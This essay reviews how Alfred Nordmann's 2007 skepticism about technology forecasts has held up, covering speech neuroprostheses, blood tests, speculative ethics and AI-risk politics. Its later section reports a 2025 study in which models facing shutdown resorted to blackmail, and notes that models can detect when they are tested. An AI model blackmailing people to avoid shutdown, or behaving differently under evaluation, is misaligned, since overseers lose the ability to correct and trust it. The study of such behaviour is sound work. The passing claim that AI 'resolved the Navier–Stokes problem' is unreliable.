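In a note to the 2007 paper, Nordmann argued that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to "a speech-like communication of thought". He added that thoughts might not be located in individual brains, because meaning is shared between people. That may be true, but the workshop had forecast only the speed of communication. A decoder that reads intended mouth movements can reach that speed whether or not thoughts are located in individual brains.

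Decoding inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, comes closer to what Nordmann had in mind. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, three participants imagined saying sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. The word error rate was 14 to 33 percent with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54 percent for the two participants who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary. This is still some way from reading thoughts, since the participants were rehearsing particular sentences.

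Language models also make it harder to tell how much a decoder has read from the brain. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that when a system decodes words or meanings, its predictions from language patterns can outweigh the neural evidence. The system may then produce a fluent sentence that the person never intended. Decoding individual speech sounds reduces this risk but makes the system more sensitive to noise.

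Nordmann and the sociologist of technology Arie Rip raised another technical objection in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). They argued that the brain adapts to implants, so nobody could predict how the combined system would perform. In the home study, the signals used for speech stayed fairly stable for more than 18 months, and software that kept retraining itself in the background dealt with the slow changes. Khajehnejad and colleagues report that users' adaptation can even improve a decoder's performance.

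Nordmann was right to reject the 2020 date. Six years later, the best sustained everyday use is about a third of the speed of conversation. But his reasons would have led a reader in 2008 to expect much less than researchers have achieved, because he assumed they had to understand thought before they could make communication fast. He has also been right so far to doubt the more ambitious idea that healthy people would use implants to communicate faster than they can talk. No system comes near that, and few people who can speak would accept brain surgery for a slower substitute.

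### More data from a drop of blood

Nordmann's second example was the blood-testing "lab on a chip". He called it a fine achievement, but doubted that a second Moore's Law would transform diagnosis. He also thought it premature to worry that doctors would soon routinely warn patients of approaching diseases they couldn't cure. He wrote that nobody could do much with "mountains of data" without great advances in biology and pathology. He and Rip later made a stricter claim, that more data do not increase diagnostic power unless researchers can establish a causal link between a measurement and a disease.

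The collapse of Theranos seems to confirm Nordmann's doubts about the blood tests. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003. It promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Theranos ran most of its tests on conventional machines. The company dissolved in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

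But Theranos failed at an earlier step than the one Nordmann questioned. Many of its tests were routine, such as cholesterol, and doctors already knew how to interpret them. The company couldn't run them reliably on such small samples. Nordmann had taken the measurements for granted and doubted their medical use, so the scandal supports his general distrust of visionary claims more than his argument about diagnosis.

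Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease provide better evidence about that argument. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first one, made by Fujirebio, for people aged 55 and over who already have symptoms. It uses ordinary blood from a vein to measure the ratio of two proteins linked to the disease's plaques and tangles in the brain. In a study of 499 people, brain scans or spinal-fluid tests confirmed about 92 percent of the positive results and 97 percent of the negative ones, though up to a fifth of patients got no clear answer. The test is useful because researchers learned which proteins to measure through decades of work on the pathology of Alzheimer's, which is what Nordmann said diagnosis would need.

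It also makes the worry he dismissed more pressing. Existing drugs can slow Alzheimer's modestly but can't stop it, and the proteins begin to change years before symptoms appear. Regulators have not cleared the Fujirebio test for healthy people, so doctors are not yet giving the routine warnings he ridiculed. But people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, already faced this dilemma in 2008. Since 1993, a genetic blood test has been able to tell healthy people that they will almost certainly develop it. Nordmann admitted in 2007 that any incurable illness raises this problem, and objected only to the assumption that new technology would soon make it much more common.

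Blood tests that screen for many cancers at once come closest to the mountains of data Nordmann described. Galleri, made by the US company Grail, examines chemical marks on DNA fragments in the blood. Software trained on samples from people with and without cancer looks for patterns that tumours leave. In results from about 23,000 people that Grail presented in October 2025, the test flagged 216, of whom 133 had cancer. It missed about 60 percent of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year.

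These results count against the strict version of Nordmann and Rip's claim. As with the speech decoders, software found useful patterns without anyone having to explain each one. The benefit to patients is less clear. In February 2026, Grail announced that yearly screening with Galleri had not produced a statistically significant reduction in the number of cancers found at stages III and IV in a trial of 142,000 people in England. Nordmann was wrong to suppose that more data would be of little use without a full understanding of disease, but he was right that it would take a long time to get from a better blood test to better medicine.

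## Speculative ethics, trust in experts and the debate over AI risk

Nordmann's essay has only a few sentences on the moral harm of bad forecasts. He makes the full argument in *If and Then*, where he attacks "speculative ethics", his name for moral debate about technologies that do not exist and may never.

### The moral argument

Nordmann describes a mistake he calls the "if-and-then", in which a sentence begins with something that might happen and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, as if the event were already on its way. His clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the if-and-then version, anyone who questions research on immortality today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann quotes nobody who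 says quite this. The closest is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

Nordmann's main objection is that ethicists, journalists and the public have limited moral concern to give, and worrying about thought-reading machines diverts it from things that are already happening. In 2007 he thought people were neglecting two such developments. One was deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes can change a patient's mood as well as stop a tremor. The other was the use of radio tags and sensors to build computers into everyday surroundings. His concern about the second has held up well. Apple began selling the iPhone two months after the paper appeared, and within a decade most adults in rich countries carried a phone that could record where they went.

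Nordmann also accuses nanotechnology's promoters of confusing physical possibility with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, but it is technically possible only if people can build it. He takes the point from the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart, whose example of something that exists only in mathematics was a machine that succeeds at Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person. That example no longer works, because in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The distinction is still valid, but it doesn't help predict what people will soon be able to build.

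Nordmann also argues that nobody can judge a future in which humans have become something else, because any standard we apply comes from who we are now. He thinks, for example, that we have no vantage point from which to say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi. This argument may trouble people who hope to upload their minds, but it matters much less for AI risk, because people can object to being killed without imagining a new kind of human being.

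### Bostrom's "big assumption"

One of Nordmann's targets was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written about machine intelligence in a 2006 essay for Demos. Bostrom thought that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. In his view, anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was therefore "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false".

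Nordmann accused Bostrom of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. He compared Bostrom to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. People who warn about global warming have to produce evidence, he wrote, whereas Bostrom expected the doubters to justify themselves. He made the same complaint about a paper by Bostrom and Toby Ord, who suspected that opposition to enhancing intelligence often came from a bias towards the status quo. They asked people who would neither raise nor lower human intelligence to explain why its present level was best.

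Nordmann overstated what Bostrom had said. Bostrom's passage gives no probabilities and concludes only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. But Nordmann was right that the passage offers no evidence for 2050 rather than, say, 2500, and even the claim that something "could well turn out to be false" needs some evidence.

With 24 years left until 2050, Bostrom's position has held up better so far. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In their 2023 survey, the date was 2047. These surveys are shaky evidence, since the researchers in 2023 also put the full automation of human jobs at 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the 2047 date. Still, anyone who now left human-level AI out of a description of 2050 would have to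 defend the omission. Nordmann had asked for better information before any discussion of consequences, and the evidence since then about what machines can do favours Bostrom.

### Is speculation worth the attention?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether a concern is speculative is beside the point. She argued that people should work on whatever does the most good, which sometimes means preparing for an unlikely event because it would be so bad. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is equivalent, on average, to the certain loss of 10,000 lives. If ethicists waited for a technology to become likely, scientists would have to develop it without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical work would never begin.

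Her argument needs a probability, but Nordmann objects that nobody has one for many of these technologies. It also risks proving too much, because when the stakes are high enough, almost any probability above zero justifies the effort, and people can imagine endless catastrophes.

In 2009 Nordmann and Rip quoted a book on nanoethics whose editors thought that even remote scenarios deserved consideration if they were disruptive enough. They answered that this would be fine if attention were unlimited, but that remote scenarios were drawing it away from more likely developments. Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts while hardly anyone examined the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how people dealt with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it,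 because the debate made the technology look powerful.

This doesn't refute Roache, since she would count opportunity cost too. The dispute becomes one about quantities, which neither side measured. Nordmann and Rip's own history also suggests that the supply of attention can grow. In 2003 ethicists at Toronto complained that there was almost no serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology, and six years later there were more than 100 papers and reports. Grand visions may have attracted some of the people who did this work.

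Later writers both defended and criticized speculative ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) replies to Nordmann and Rip, drawing on environmental ethics and computing to argue that speculation can reveal values and questions people would otherwise miss. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson accepts far-fetched cases in basic moral theory if the theory is meant to hold in them, but finds them harder to defend in applied ethics, where they can do harm by drawing attention away from urgent problems.

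Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, proposed a compromise in 2010. He thought early reflection on uncertain futures was worthwhile but should be called "explorative philosophy" rather than "ethics". In his view, such work can clarify concepts and sort more plausible futures from less plausible ones, but advice about what to do should wait until there is something definite to advise on. This is close to Nordmann's own position, which accepted thought experiments as long as nobody took them for forecasts. He and Nordmann have since co-edited a book on how ideas of the future affect the present.

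### AI risk enters politics

In 2008 only a few small groups worked on the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wider public in 2014, and ChatGPT later made it a political issue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May, leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

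Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace the idea from there into government. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. California's legislature passed a bill to require safety testing of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues also credit the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to make existential risk central to US policy. This seems backwards, since Andreessen has campaigned against AI regulation and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

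By early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers to stop work on the most advanced systems. The same month, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

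### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Nordmann's complaint has returned in a new form, as the argument that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now through biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. *Nature*'s editors made this argument in June 2023. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also attribute it to the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, the philosopher David Thorstad, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta. Heffernan (2023) goes further and calls the fear of superintelligent machines a psychological displacement that lets the industry avoid responsibility for damage to society and the environment. Bareis and colleagues use Nordmann's own phrase for the fault. One of them, Reinhard Heil, had commented on *If and Then* before it was published.

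Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint into causal claims. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate and draws legislators' attention to future systems. Swoboda and colleagues reply to the first claim that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear, and that larger budgets could pay for work on both present and future harms. Their co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for a pause, so the paper isn't neutral, but it is fair to ask the critics for evidence. The critics are also unlikely allies. Gebru regards the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI, while Clegg, who also disliked the warnings, spoke for one of the biggest investors.

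In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price objected to *Nature*'s editorial on much the same grounds as Roache. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to worry about extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the worry makes people neglect everything else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants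 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

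This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or misinformation. It is much less relevant to Nordmann's version. He worried that attention is limited, and someone filling in these rating scales can be very concerned about everything at once, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulation.

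Campaigners may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than extinction does. They want stronger AI governance and think years of warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public. If they are right, such warnings are unlikely to be distracting the public from other issues, though they may still distract experts and officials.

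The most developed alternative to talk of catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in 2025. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. They reject technological determinism and appeal to history, as Nordmann does, but unlike him they examine the catastrophic scenarios one by one and recommend policies that would help in many different futures, such as stronger defences against misuse.

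AI has had weak economic effects so far, which fits their forecast well. Their argument is less reassuring about AI companies themselves, which can use a new model to help develop the next one almost immediately. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research Claude now leads suggests adoption is not slow everywhere.

### What Nordmann has written about AI

Nordmann's publication list, *Literaturverzeichnis / Publications*, includes a good deal of work on AI, but no title from 2013 onwards mentions the Singularity or AI risk. He has been interested in how AI affects ideas and images, and has written about AI in science fiction and how machines interpret things. *AI and the Metaphor of the Divine* (2023), written with the political scientist Daria Bylieva, discusses comparisons between AI and God.

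Nordmann returned briefly to the warnings in *Ontolytic Effects of AI* (Bylieva and Nordmann, 2025), a paper on responsible innovation. Bylieva and Nordmann find it unclear whether the 2023 call for a pause was a warning about human-level AI or an advertisement for it. They agree with two other scholars that predictions of prosperity and of doom complement each other, since both put AI at the centre of history and leave its direction to large companies. They also object that researchers and industry figures drew up the early principles for AI without meaningful public involvement. Nordmann is repeating his earlier argument against enthusiasts and doomsayers, and again he does not ask whether the doomsayers might be right.

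Elsewhere in the paper, Bylieva and Nordmann write that generative AI is capable of "no genuine novelty" because it can only process what a culture has already accumulated. They are thinking of image generators, which tend to draw any "Indian person" as an old man in a turban. As a general claim, it was out of date within a year or so, when AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### The global-warming test

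Nordmann did accept one forecast of disaster, global warming. He wrote in 2007 that people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, without having to assume any new capability or scientific breakthrough. They then looked for ways to slow or stop it, he said, rather than working out the ethics of life under water.

Concern about AI-assisted hacking easily meets this standard. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with the model doing most of the work. Software makers can fix the flaws that such attacks exploit, and AI developers can restrict who uses their models.

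Weapons are a harder case. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it generated thousands of possible chemical warfare agents. Many steps separate designing a molecule from making it, and evidence on how much AI would help an amateur in a laboratory is mixed. But those steps rely on skills and equipment that already exist, and governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

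Loss of control partly passes this test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave some of them access to an executive's secrets. In one version, which revealed that the executive planned to shut the model down, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of the runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The result is still evidence about an existing system, and developers can respond with more testing and closer monitoring. Human extinction caused by a superintelligence does not pass the test, because it depends on abilities that no developer has demonstrated, and no accepted model connects present conditions to that outcome as physics connects emissions to temperature.

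But global warming may be a poor model for a danger that arrives quickly. Svante Arrhenius calculated the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate in 1896, and governments had most of a century to become convinced. If AI research speeds itself up, as in Cotra's naive extrapolation, governments might have a year.

Nordmann also offered an easier test. He wrote that a reader can recognize a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether it underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. In 2007 very little money went into building machines with general intelligence. Bylieva and Nordmann report that by 2023 all the big technology companies had announced that they meant to build them. By Nordmann's own test, the idea has become a proper subject for moral debate. He wanted people to ask why they should accept any such vision now, and the nonprofits that sued the developers in November 2026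 are asking a court to consider that question.

### Who checks the experts?

Nordmann partly blamed the Singularity's popularity on experts who take one another's claims on trust. Experts are strict about extraordinary claims in their own discipline, he argued, but in a large project a physiologist and an electronics engineer both want to believe their combined work will do wonders. In 2009 Nordmann and Rip added that scientists had few incentives or institutions to provide "reality checks".

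AI research now has some reality checks of the kind they wanted, such as METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. But because of Anthropic's redactions, an outside reader has to trust METR much as Nordmann's physiologist trusts the engineer. The tests have weaknesses too. Bareis and colleagues cite researchers who think that scores on narrow tasks reveal little about general ability, and developers have found that some models can detect when they are being tested.

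In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, whereas Nordmann feared that people would overestimate it. The same specialists and superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and 0.38 percent respectively, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Bareis and colleagues warn that such figures give an unjustified impression of precision, which seems right for the extinction estimates.

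Nordmann's suspicion about money has held up better. He was thinking of research grants, and the sums at stake in AI are now far larger. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Bareis and colleagues argue that the companies also profit from alarm, because talk of uncontrollable machines makes their products seem powerful. That may be true of some statements, but it doesn't explain why employees would tell reporters that their own firm's best model is unsafe to release, which would probably lead to delays and regulation.

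Nordmann's account fits the AI debate worst in its prediction that few experts would challenge bold claims. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while LeCun has repeatedly called such fears absurd. All three can judge one another's claims without having to trust experts in an unfamiliar field, and they have argued in public for years without reaching agreement.
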